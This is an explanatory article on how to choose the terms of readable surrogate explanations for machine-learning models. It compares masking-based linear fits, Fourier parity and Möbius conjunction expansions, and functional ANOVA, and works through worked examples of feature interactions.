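# Readable function classes: which terms an explanation may use, and how much interaction people can understand

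## Explaining a model with a short list of terms

A readable function class is a set of simple functions from which people choose an explanation of a machine-learning model. The model is a function whose parameters a computer has adjusted to fit data. It takes an input, such as a loan application or a film review, and returns an output, such as a probability of default or a score for how favourable the review is. An explanation here is a simpler function that approximates the model and that a person can read. It multiplies each of a few terms by a weight and adds the results, and each term depends on only one or a few parts of the input. The designer of the explanation chooses the permitted terms, and the readable class contains every function that can be written with them. Anything the model does that these functions cannot express goes unexplained.

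An explanation's features are the parts of the input it refers to. In a table of loan applicants, a feature is a column, such as income. For language models, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) allows features of any size, such as word fragments, sentences or patches of an image. The features can differ from the quantities the model computes with. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a text classifier that works on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. The explanation refers only to whether each word is present.

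### Black boxes and models built to be read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for functions too complicated for any human to understand and for functions that a company keeps secret. Deep neural networks are the usual example of complexity, and COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is an example of secrecy.

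Researchers can leave a finished model unchanged and fit an explanation to its behaviour, which is called post-hoc explanation. They can instead build a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules, so it needs no separate explanation.

Rudin argues for building readable models wherever the stakes are high. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. A post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and users often cannot tell where. An explanation can also match a model's predictions without giving the model's reasons. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, and both correlate with race in the data. An explanation that refers to race could reproduce the predictions fairly well even though the model does not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistakenly treated such an explanation as an account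 of how COMPAS works. Rudin also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors.

That argument is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, accept it when there is a moderate number of meaningful features, but found that readable models did much worse than deep networks on text, images and audio, which have millions of features. Post-hoc analysis has long been the default for neural models, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026).

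The gap for text has since narrowed. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, a language model with a built-in layer of human-readable concepts. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues promise reliable answers to specific questions, but do not claim that a person can understand the whole network. One such question is how much the output would change if a given word were absent, which post-hoc methods are also used to answer for ordinary models.

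### Masking

Masking means removing or blanking some features of an input to see how the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found masking in 26 explanation methods. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a factor is present with one where it is absent. The 26 methods differ in how they remove features, which output they track and how they summarize the results.

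Removing a feature is difficult because most models require a complete input, so something has to replace the feature, and the replacement can carry information of its own. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that zeros or average values can put black or grey dots into an image, and that blurring leaves the coarse shapes visible. For text, the paper recommends replacing the word (such as "green" in "He is a green hand") with a special mask token to avoid such artifacts. But Madsen and colleagues argue that a masked input is informative only if the model was trained on masked inputs; otherwise the output reflects how the model extrapolates to strange text. Training a model to fill in blanks exposes it to many masked sentences, but training it only to predict the next word may expose it to none, so the objection seems right for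 models trained only on next-word prediction.

The output also has to be a single number. For a classifier, Kang and colleagues use the score of the "positive" class before it is converted into a probability. For a model that writes text, they measure how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the masked input.

Once the input, the stand-in and the output are settled, each feature has only two states, kept or masked. An input with *n* features therefore has 2ⁿ on/off patterns, and the model assigns a number to each. Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) stress in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* that this involves no simplification. The model may accept any real-valued input, but a masking method only runs the model on those 2ⁿ versions of one input. This limits the scope of the explanation, since masking "never" does not show what would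 happen if the reviewer had written "rarely".

The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" has six words, so it has 64 patterns. Twenty words have about a million, and a 200-word review has roughly 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. Nobody could compute or read a table that large, so an explanation has to summarise it.

### "Never fails"

Kang and colleagues use the sentence about the actress because it contains a double negative. Masking "never" turns the model's score from positive to negative. A two-word example with invented numbers shows why this causes trouble. Let *a* be 1 when "never" is kept and 0 when it is masked, and let *b* do the same for "fails". The sentiment score is 0 when both words are masked, −1 when only one is kept, and +1 when both are kept.

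| Words kept | Score | Best linear fit | Score minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| "never" only | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| "fails" only | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| both | +1 | +0.25 | +0.75 |

The formula −*a* − *b* + 3*ab* reproduces all four scores. The degree of a term (many authors say "order") is the number of features it contains, so *a* and *b* have degree one and *ab* has degree two. A six-word sentence allows 6 terms of degree one, 15 of degree two and 20 of degree three. Including the higher degrees and a constant, there are 64 terms, one for each pattern.

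The term *ab* is there because the two words interact. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) says that two features interact when the effect of one depends on the state of the other. Adding "never" to the blank phrase lowers the score by 1, while adding it to "fails" raises the score by 2. The difference between those effects is 3, the weight on *ab*. In the paper's formal definition, features interact if the function does not equal any sum of parts that each leave out one of them. If the score were a part depending on "never" plus a part depending on "fails", adding "never" would have the same effect whether or not "fails" was there. Interactions need not be products (sin(*x*₁ + *x*₂) contains one too), but a weighted sum of a constant, *a*, *b* and *ab* can express any function of two on/off features.

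Now suppose the explanation may use only terms of degree one. The best linear fit, meaning the one with the smallest total squared error over the four patterns, is −0.75 + 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*. The weight of +0.5 is the average of the two effects of adding a word, −1 and +2. (Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing an output among features, also give each word +0.5 here.)

Fidelity is how closely an explanation reproduces the model's outputs, and the usual measure is the share of variance explained, or R². The squared distances of the four scores from their mean of −0.25 add up to 2.75. The fit is off by 0.75 on each of the four patterns, so its squared errors add up to 2.25, and R² is 1 − 2.25/2.75 = 2/11, or about 18%. Adding the single term *ab* makes the fit exact.

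The low number reflects how misleading the linear explanation is. A reader would conclude that "fails" is a mildly favourable word and that the blank phrase is the most negative version, when the model scores the blank phrase as neutral. Kang and colleagues describe the same error in the full sentence, where methods that score words one at a time assign positive scores to "never" and "fails" separately and miss their combined effect.

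Each word has a weight of −1 in the exact formula and +0.5 in the fit because the two separate main effects from interaction differently. A feature's main effect is the part of the output that depends on that feature alone. The −1 is the effect of a word when the other is masked. But the product *ab* is not all interaction, because it is larger on average when *a* is 1 than when *a* is 0. According to *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020), a product is a pure interaction only if its two variables are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Switches coded 0 and 1 have a mean of one half over the four patterns, and single-word terms can account for two thirds of the variance of *ab*. The best linear approximation to 3*ab* contains 1.5*a* + 1.5*b*. Moving that share to the single words changes each weight from −1 to +0.5, and the remainder is the last column of the table.

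*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) recommends this convention, which uses "interaction" only for the variance that main effects cannot explain. Under it, the interaction accounts for 9/11 of the variance in "never fails". Without some convention, a statement such as "the main effect of 'never' is negative" is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

### Which terms, and who decides

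Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) masks random subsets of an input's features and fits a weighted sum of single features to the model's outputs. Masked inputs closer to the full input count more in the fit. The user sees a short list of words or image patches, each with a number for how much it raised or lowered the output.

Giving nearby patterns more weight does not fix the example. As the weight on the blank phrase shrinks towards zero, the fit approaches −3 + 2*a* + 2*b*, which matches the other three patterns exactly and misses the blank phrase by 3 points. Each word now gets +2, which is the loss from deleting that word but not the word's effect by itself. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring the fit and showing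 it to the user, and perhaps using it to choose between families of explanation. Their framework permits other families, such as decision trees, and as Weld and Bansal note, it leaves the choice of family and features to the developer.

Choosing the terms looks easy for "never fails", where adding one term raises fidelity from 18% to 100%. It is harder for a 200-word review, which has 19,900 pairs of words and about 1.3 million triples. Zhang and colleagues do not fix the list of allowed terms. They write that it "may differ case by case" and could include a single term of degree four if people find that combination easy to understand.

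In the United States, a lender that refuses a credit application must disclose its principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The explanation can therefore be a short list of features without weights or even plus or minus signs.

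European law calls for a different kind of explanation. In a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release, says it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Interactions matter a good deal for such an explanation. The equal-weight linear fit to "never fails" implies that deleting one word lowers the score by half a point, but it actually lowers it by two points.

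In *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) conclude that the threshold for an acceptable explanation depends on the context and on who is assessing it. An auditor may want more technical detail than a policyholder can use. Neither the US commentary nor the European press release mentions reasons that combine two factors. This leaves open which terms an explanation may use, and whether the developer, the regulator or the reader should decide.

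## Defining what counts as readable by listing the allowed terms

Zhang and colleagues define readability relative to a list of allowed terms, called C. A function is "C-readable" if it is a weighted sum of terms on that list. The definition does not settle who should draw up the list, but it makes it easy to calculate what is lost with each choice of terms. The calculation uses Fourier analysis, and the paper first appeared in 2022 as *Consistent and Truthful Interpretation with Fourier Analysis*.

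### Parity terms and the Fourier expansion

The terms on the list are products of features, called parity terms. Each feature has the value +1 when it is kept and −1 when it is masked, instead of 1 and 0. A product is therefore +1 if an even number of its features are masked and −1 if an odd number are. For example, *x*₁*x*₂ is +1 when both features are kept or both are masked, and −1 when exactly one is masked. An input with *n* features has 2ⁿ parity terms, one for each subset of the features, and the empty subset gives the constant 1.

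Any function of the on/off patterns is a weighted sum of parity terms, and only one set of weights works. O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on functions of this kind, proves this by building the sum. For each pattern there is a product of factors such as (1 + *x*₁)/2 and (1 − *x*₂)/2 that equals 1 on that pattern and 0 on all the others. Multiplying each product by the function's value on its pattern, adding the results and expanding the brackets leaves a sum of parity terms. The weights are unique because there are exactly as many parity terms as patterns. The sum is the function's Fourier expansion,

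*f*(*x*) = Σ *f̂*(*S*) χ_S(*x*),

where *S* runs over all subsets of the features, χ_S is the parity term for *S*, and the weight *f̂*(*S*) is its Fourier coefficient. The invented scores for "never fails" have the expansion

−0.25 + 0.25*x*₁ + 0.25*x*₂ + 0.75*x*₁*x*₂.

All the terms except the last make up the best linear fit from the previous section, written in the new coding. The last term is the column of that fit's errors.

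The expansion splits neatly because different parity terms are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero over all the patterns. For example, when *x*₁*x*₂ is multiplied by *x*₂*x*₃, the factor *x*₂ appears twice and drops out because its square is always 1. This leaves *x*₁*x*₃, which is +1 on half the patterns and −1 on the other half. Because of orthogonality, the coefficient of any parity term is the average, over all the patterns, of the function times that term. For the pair in "never fails", the four products are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the coefficient is 0.75.

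It also makes the average of *f*² equal the sum of the squared coefficients, a result known as Parseval's identity. Squaring the expansion produces the square of every term plus cross products, and the cross products average to zero. Since the constant's coefficient is the mean, the squares of the other coefficients add up to the function's variance. In "never fails" those squares are 1/16, 1/16 and 9/16, so the single words account for 2/11 of the variance and the pair for 9/11, as before.

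### What a list allows

A function is C-readable if its coefficient is zero for every parity term outside C. Zhang and colleagues give three examples. If C contains only the single features, the readable functions are the linear ones. If C contains every term up to degree two, functions with pairwise interactions are readable too. The designer can then add one higher-degree term, such as *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄, because it may be "an important empirical factor that people can easily understand". For an input with ten features, these three versions of C have 10, 55 and 56 terms, not counting the constant.

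The C-readable functions form a subspace, which means that adding two of them, or multiplying one by a number, gives another. The best C-readable explanation of a model is the function in this subspace closest to the model. The lecture notes *Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) show how to find it when C contains every term up to some degree, and the same argument works for any list. By Parseval's identity, an explanation's mean squared error comes from wrong weights on listed terms and from terms missing from the list. Zhang and colleagues call the error from wrong weights the truthful gap. Copying the model's coefficients for the listed terms removes this gap, and only a longer list can remove the rest of the error. The best explanation is therefore the model's Fourier expansion with the unlisted terms removed.

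With parity terms, a term's best weight does not depend on the other terms on the list. In the explanation of "never fails", each word has a weight of 0.25 whether or not the list includes the pair. With features coded 1 and 0, adding the pair changed the weight of each word from +0.5 to −1.

### An example with three features

Suppose a fraud filter outputs 1 if a payment is large, foreign and made at night, and 0 otherwise. Masking replaces a feature with an ordinary value, so the output is 1 only on the pattern that keeps all three. O'Donnell's construction gives the expansion at once. The function is the product of (1 + *x*₁)/2, (1 + *x*₂)/2 and (1 + *x*₃)/2, which is

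⅛ (1 + *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ + *x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃).

All eight coefficients are 1/8, and each of the seven non-constant terms contributes 1/64 to the variance. The three single features therefore account for 3/7 of the variance, or 43%. Adding the three pairs raises the share to 6/7, or 86%, and the triple accounts for the rest.

| Features kept | Number of patterns | Filter's output | Best fit, degree 1 | Best fit, degree 2 |
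|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| two | 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| one | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| none | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.125 |

The degree-1 explanation would lead a reader to think that a large foreign payment made during the day is a quarter of the way to an alarm, but the filter gives it 0. The degree-2 explanation is always within 0.125 of the filter's value, so a cut-off at one half would reproduce the filter's decisions.

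*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the two-feature version for a masked model, with four coefficients of size 1/4. Two are negative because the paper codes a kept feature as −1. This coding doesn't affect the squared coefficients or the shares of variance.

The parity of three features, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, has one non-zero coefficient, at degree three. Single features and pairs capture none of its variance, so the best explanation of degree two is the constant 0. A chain of negations works a little like this, since each negation reverses the verdict. Long parities are probably rare in language models, though. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) cites earlier work which found that transformers, the networks behind most language models, struggle to learn them. O'Donnell's example of a majority vote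 among three features has coefficients of ½ on each single feature and −½ on the triple. Single features capture three quarters of its variance and pairs add nothing, so moving from degree one to degree two would lengthen the list of allowed terms without improving fidelity.

The fraud filter is a conjunction, a function that is 1 only when all of certain features are present. A conjunction of *k* features has 2ᵏ equal coefficients, and terms up to degree *d* capture

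[C(*k*, 1) + C(*k*, 2) + … + C(*k*, *d*)] / (2ᵏ − 1)

of its variance, where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* features out of *k*. Any other features in the input make no difference.

| Features in the conjunction | Degree 1 | Up to degree 2 | Up to degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 43% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 27% | 67% | 93% |
| 5 | 16% | 48% | 81% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 17% |

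The explanation in the bottom row looks hopeless, but it is excellent when judged by average error, which can be low even when an explanation fails completely on the case the reader asked about. Bun notes that a conjunction of many features is almost the same as a constant, because nearly every pattern lacks at least one of them. With ten features, an explanation that gives the same tiny number for every input has a mean squared error below 0.001. But it fails on the pattern that matters most, the original input with nothing masked, where the model outputs 1 and even the best explanation of degree three gives only 0.17.

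The percentages also depend on how often the explainer masks each feature. They give every pattern equal weight, which is equivalent to masking each feature half the time. If the explainer masked each feature one time in ten, a degree-1 explanation of the fraud filter would capture 90% of the variance instead of 43%. Waldorp, Marsman and Borsboom (2020) met the same problem when they applied Fourier analysis to exam scoring in *Reliability of decisions based on tests*. The plain parity terms are orthogonal only if the features are independent and equally likely to take either value. Waldorp et al. call this unrealistic for test questions and adapt the method to unequal probabilities.

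Zhang and colleagues use equal weights to define the coefficients but judge the resulting explanations mainly on masking patterns close to the original input. A 20-word sentence has 1,048,576 masking patterns, but only 211 of them mask two or fewer words. A fidelity score over all patterns mostly measures fidelity on sentences with about half their words missing.

### Degree, number of terms and hand-picked lists

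An explanation may be called simple because its terms are small, because it has few of them, or because someone chose them for being familiar. People often don't say which they mean, but the mathematical literature distinguishes them. *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials* (2022) has one definition for functions whose squared coefficients lie almost entirely at or below some degree, and a more general one for functions whose squared coefficients lie almost entirely on a given family of subsets. *Sharper bounds on the Fourier concentration of DNFs* (2021) also considers functions for which some set of *M* coefficients, of any degree, accounts for almost all of the sum of squares. *On the Structure of Boolean Functions with Small Spectral Norm* (2013) calls the number of non-zero coefficients the function's sparsity.

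A function can be simple by one of these standards and extremely complicated by another.

| Function of 20 features | Degree | Terms with non-zero weight |
|---|---|---|
| sum of all 20 features | 1 | 20 |
| parity of all 20 features | 20 | 1 |
| "the first three features are present" | 3 | 8 |
| "all 20 features are present" | 20 | 1,048,576 |

A limit of degree three admits the sum but not the parity, and a limit of ten terms does the reverse. A hand-picked list could admit either, both or neither. The last row shows a drawback of parity terms, since the five-word statement "all 20 features are present" requires more than a million of them.

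A cap on degree does little to keep an explanation short. Twenty features give 20 single terms, 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 quadruples. Not counting the constant, an explanation can therefore have 210 weights at degree two and 1,350 at degree three. At two seconds per weight, reading the degree-three explanation would take 45 minutes. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues used film-review sentences of up to 50 words, and a 50-word sentence has 20,875 terms up to degree three. They divided photographs into 16 patches, which gives 696 terms up to the same degree.

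Evidence that a model is of low degree is therefore weak evidence that anybody could read it. Haris and colleagues estimate that, for four language models reading 256 tokens (words or word fragments), 2% or less of the total squared weight lies at degree 15 or higher. They added random noise to the input instead of masking it, but even if the same were true of masking, that would leave more than 10²² possible terms of degree 14 or lower on 256 features. They also found that only five to ten of the 256 tokens had a large influence on the output, although every token had some. The number of influential tokens is a separate matter from degree, because even a sum of single features can depend on every one of them. This finding is more encouraging for readability than the one about degree, because ten features have only 175 terms up to degree three.

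Limiting the number of terms controls length directly, but the explanations it allows are not the C-readable functions of any list. Two five-term explanations can add up to one with ten terms, so the allowed functions no longer form a subspace. By Parseval's identity, the best explanation with at most *M* terms keeps the *M* coefficients that are largest in absolute value. *Sharper bounds on the Fourier concentration of DNFs* states that if the absolute values of all the coefficients add up to *L*, then *L*²/ε terms are enough to bring the mean squared error down to ε. Finding those terms among 2ⁿ candidates is difficult, and a degree cap or a hand-picked list narrows the search.

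A hand-picked list can be as short as its designer likes and can include a long term that matters in a particular field. But the designer has to know which terms to include before seeing the model's coefficients. If the model relies on a combination the designer didn't think of, the explanation will leave it out.

### What the definition takes for granted

Whether a function is C-readable depends on the list C of allowed terms. The definition does not specify what makes a list readable or limit the list's length. If C contains all 2ⁿ parity terms, every model is C-readable, including the black box being explained. The word "readable" therefore adds nothing to the mathematics, and any claim about human readers needs evidence about the terms.

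Zhang and colleagues do not provide that evidence. They say that people can easily understand certain terms, and they restrict their experiments to degrees two and three, arguing that lower-order terms are easier for people when nothing else is known about the subject. Both claims are plausible, but the experiments, including those in the appendices, measure approximation error, the truthful gap and running time. None involves people reading an explanation and answering questions about it. Haris and colleagues make a similar assumption when they write that simpler functions are "inherently more interpretable".

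In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues show how weak the formal notion of interpretability is. They argue that an infinitely large language model with perfect knowledge and perfect truthfulness would be interpretable. The proof relies on the model's assumed knowledge and truthfulness, and no step requires a person to understand anything. Someone could believe everything such a model wrote about itself and still be unable to follow its calculation.

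The definition sets no limit on length because the readable functions form a subspace, which means that any weighted sum of readable functions is also readable. This property makes the best explanation easy to find, but a person who can follow each of a hundred short formulas may be unable to follow their sum. LIME, which fits a weighted sum of single features, handles length separately. It chooses a family of functions and then penalises complexity within it, usually by counting the features in use. The fitting procedure that Zhang and colleagues prefer also has a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, so its explanations may be short, but their definition counts an explanation with all 1,350 weights as exactly as readable as one with three.

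The designer also makes part of the choice before listing any terms, by deciding what counts as a feature. For long film reviews, Zhang and colleagues masked whole sentences instead of words, because a paragraph with scattered words missing can be hard to understand or even meaningless. Each feature then covers perhaps twenty words and any interactions among them. If "never fails" is likewise treated as one feature, the score is 0 without it and +1 with it, so a degree-1 explanation is exact. But the reader no longer learns that deleting just one of the words turns the score negative. Degree measures only the interaction between features, so two explanations of the same degree can hide very different amounts of interaction within features.

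A doctor who says that four symptoms together point to a disease probably means that all four are present. The familiar four-feature term *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄ is +1 in that case, but also when exactly two symptoms are present or none is. Adding this term to a list of singles and pairs does not make "all four are present" readable, because that function also needs the four triples. The share of its variance that the list captures rises only from 67% to 73%, and the best explanation on the longer list gives a patient with none of the symptoms a score of 0.25 instead of 0. A conjunction term, which equals 1 only when all its features are present, would express the doctor's rule exactly and by itself.

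## Choosing the terms: parities, conjunctions, curves and surfaces

Conjunction terms are products of features coded as 1 and 0. An input with *n* features has 2ⁿ of them, counting the constant. Like the parity terms, they form a basis, a set of terms that can express every function of the on/off patterns in exactly one way. A designer can therefore write the same model in either basis, but one version may be far longer, and the two can give different impressions of which features matter.

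### The same function in two bases

A feature *x* in the parity coding equals 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the same feature coded as 1 or 0. Any expansion in parities can be converted to one in conjunctions, or the reverse, by substituting one coding for the other and multiplying out. A conjunction of *k* features needs 2ᵏ parity terms but only one conjunction term, so the fraud filter from the previous section becomes *abc*.

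Conversion in the other direction can be just as costly. Take a function that is 1 when an odd number of three features are present. In parity terms it is ½ + ½*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, and in conjunction terms it is

*a* + *b* + *c* − 2*ab* − 2*ac* − 2*bc* + 4*abc*.

| Function of three features | Parity terms (without the constant) | Conjunction terms (without the constant) |
|---|---|---|
| all three are present | 7 | 1 |
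| an odd number are present | 1 | 7 |
| at least two are present | 4 | 4 |
| at least one is present | 7 | 7 |

The highest degree is three throughout the table. Converting between the bases replaces each feature with an expression in that feature alone, so it never changes the highest degree. Allowing all terms up to degree two therefore gives the same readable class in both bases. The choice of basis matters when the designer picks individual terms or limits their number.

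The choice of terms also affects how much of a model lies at each degree. In conjunction terms, "at least two of three" is *ab* + *ac* + *bc* − 2*abc*, which has pairs and a triple but no single features. In parity terms, the same function has three single features and a triple but no pairs. Anyone who reports that a model "works mainly through pairs" therefore needs to name the basis.

Deleting every term above degree one from a parity expansion leaves the best linear fit, but someone who shortens a conjunction expansion has to refit the remaining weights. For example, deleting the pair term from −*a* − *b* + 3*ab*, the formula for "never fails", leaves a sum that is exact on three of the four patterns but gives −2 instead of +1 for the phrase itself.

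### Conjunctions and the Möbius transform

The formula for the conjunction weights is the Möbius transform. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, define it as

*F*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) *f*(*T*), summed over all subsets *T* of *S*,

where *f*(*T*) is the model's output when only the features in *T* are kept. For a single feature, this is the output with that feature alone minus the output on the blank input. For a pair, it is the output with both, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither. In "never fails" that makes 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3. Each weight is the part of the output on *S* that the smaller terms inside *S* have not already supplied.

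The model's output on any pattern is the sum of the weights of the terms whose features are all present. On the unmasked input, that sum includes every weight. John Harsanyi used the same quantities in game theory in 1963, and many authors call them Harsanyi dividends or Harsanyi interactions. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) calls them AND interactions.

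*Learning to Understand* applies the transform to the score that BERT, a language model, gives the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". "Never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative weight, but the pair has a large positive one. All the weights add up to +0.98. Masking "never" removes every term that contains the word, and the remaining weights add up to −0.96.

The best argument for conjunctions is that a reader who wants to know what happens without a word can cross out the terms that contain it and add up the rest. With parity terms, masking a word reverses the sign of every term that contains it, and nothing drops out. Jin and colleagues preferred conjunctions for a similar reason when they studied random masking. If each feature is kept with probability λ, the average output has the same conjunction terms, and the weight of a term with k features is multiplied by λ^k. In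 the parity basis, part of each term's weight moves to smaller terms.

Conjunctions read like rules, but a conjunction's weight is not the full effect of the rule. The +3 for "never fails" is added to two weights of −1, so together they contribute only +1. Some simple statements also need many terms. For example, "at least one of these ten features is present" takes 1,023 conjunctions with alternating signs. It takes experiments to learn whether people find conjunctions easier than other logical forms.

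### Parities and noise

The main argument for parities is that their coefficients can be estimated more accurately. Suppose each model output contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ, which might represent thousands of small terms that the explanation ignores. The Möbius formula for a conjunction of *k* features adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs, so its error grows to 2^(*k*/2) σ. A parity's Fourier coefficient is an average over all 2ⁿ outputs, so its error shrinks to σ/2^(*n*/2).

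For a triple in a ten-feature input, the error is 2.8σ for the conjunction weight and 0.03σ for the parity coefficient. This comparison overstates the parities' advantage, because a conjunction of three features with weight 1 has parity coefficients of only 1/8. Relative to the size of the coefficient, the parity estimate is still about 11 times more precise, but it uses 1,024 outputs where the Möbius formula uses eight. Someone who already knows which few conjunctions matter can avoid much of the problem by fitting their weights to all the outputs.

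The problem is serious when nobody knows which terms matter. Kang and colleagues write that amplified noise made their earlier conjunction-based algorithm fail in practice, which is why SPEX uses parities. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025), which uses conjunctions, also warns that a little noise in the output may change the weights significantly, especially for high-degree terms. Its method estimates a small error term and removes it before computing the weights.

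### How short the expansions are in practice

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues computed the complete Möbius transform for three models with about 20 features each: a tree-based model for diagnosing breast cancer and two BERT models, one for sentiment and one for answering questions. Of about a million possible terms, a few thousand reproduced the outputs almost perfectly. That is sparse for an algorithm, but too many weights for a person to read.

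In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) get much shorter expansions by adding OR terms, which equal 1 if at least one of their features is present. They tested image classifiers, language models and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, using nine or ten features per input. The average number of terms with sizeable weights per input ranged from 10 to 79, depending on the model. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs on all masked versions of the inputs with an R² of 0.997.

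Some of this brevity comes from the freedom to choose among expansions. Ten features have 1,024 patterns, but the combined list has about twice as many AND and OR terms. The terms therefore no longer form a basis, and infinitely many sets of weights fit the model exactly. The method chooses a set that minimises the sum of the absolute weights, as *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN* describes. This is a sensible way to get a short explanation, but another exact expansion might contain different rules. Even the short version can have dozens of weights for an input of ten words.

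Zhang, Ren and Lou also give a mathematical argument for why the expansions are short. It applies when an input's average output rises steadily as more features are kept, and they find that most inputs meet this condition. The invented scores for "never fails" don't meet it because they fall before they rise.

They found that the same terms recur across inputs, which is their most useful result for anyone drawing up a list by hand. For a model that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces, a fixed dictionary of 100 terms covered 83% of the sizeable terms in an average photograph. For motorbikes in the shape classifier, the figure was 69%. A designer could therefore choose terms by first studying similar inputs, though the list would still miss a substantial minority.

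No basis gives the shortest expansion for every subject. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) mentions goods that are complements or substitutes. A left shoe and a right shoe are valuable only together, so their value is a conjunction. Two tickets for the same seat are worth no more than one, so their value is an OR.

### From switches to curves and surfaces

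Features such as age or income have many possible values, and masking them is only one way to study their effects. A term that depends on one such feature is a curve, and a term that depends on two is a surface. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up one curve per feature, and a GA2M also includes surfaces for selected pairs of features. A surface can also be drawn as several curves for one feature, one for each range of the other.

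The standard way to split a function into such terms is the functional ANOVA, or Hoeffding decomposition. ANOVA is short for "analysis of variance", and the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the method in 1948. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, write it as

*f*(*X*) = *f*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ) + …,

continuing up to a term that contains every feature. If the features are independent, the constant *f*₀ is the average output. The curve for age gives the average output at each age, minus the constant. The surface for age and income gives the average output at each combination, minus the two curves and the constant. Higher terms follow the same pattern of alternating additions and subtractions as the Möbius transform. The difference is that the Möbius transform blanks the features outside a term, while the functional ANOVA averages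 over their values.

*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) shows that the functional ANOVA is the same as the Fourier expansion when the features are independent and equally likely to be on or off. Each ANOVA term must average to zero over each of its features, so when a feature has two equally likely values, the term must take opposite values at them. The term therefore changes sign whenever any one of its features switches, which makes it a parity term times a constant.

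If every feature is present independently with probability *p*, the ANOVA terms are multiples of products of (*a* − *p*). These products are the parity terms, apart from scale, at *p* = ½, and they become the conjunction terms as *p* approaches 0. The choice between the two bases is therefore partly a choice of reference point, because parities describe departures from an average half-masked input and conjunctions describe departures from a blank one.

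Real features are rarely independent. When they are dependent, the 2025 paper divides each parity term by the probability of the values its features take. Each new term is still uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features. However, the terms for two different pairs of features can be correlated, so the variance no longer splits into separate shares.

If some combinations of values never occur, the decomposition may not even be unique. Missing combinations are common because tables often store a category such as "marital status" as several yes/no columns, exactly one of which is "yes". The paper says that there is no generally accepted decomposition in this case, and it uses a penalty on the weights to choose one.

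Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, give a small example of how this can distort the degree. The example has five on/off variables, and only four of the 32 possible patterns occur. In those four patterns, the output equals the third variable, the fourth variable, the product of the first two, and the product of all five. Setting the function to zero on the other 28 patterns gives eight parity terms the same coefficient of 1/8, including the third variable alone and the product of all five. An analyst could then report a five-way interaction in a function that one variable predicts perfectly. Reing and colleagues search for large coefficients but reject terms that simpler combinations can replace.

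### One function, several sets of main effects

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich et al.) shows that the same problem arises when every combination of feature values occurs. Suppose a loan model gives one risk point to applicants who both rent their home and have recently changed jobs, and none to anyone else. Each row of this table describes that model exactly.

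| Form | Renting | Recent job change | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | +1 if both |
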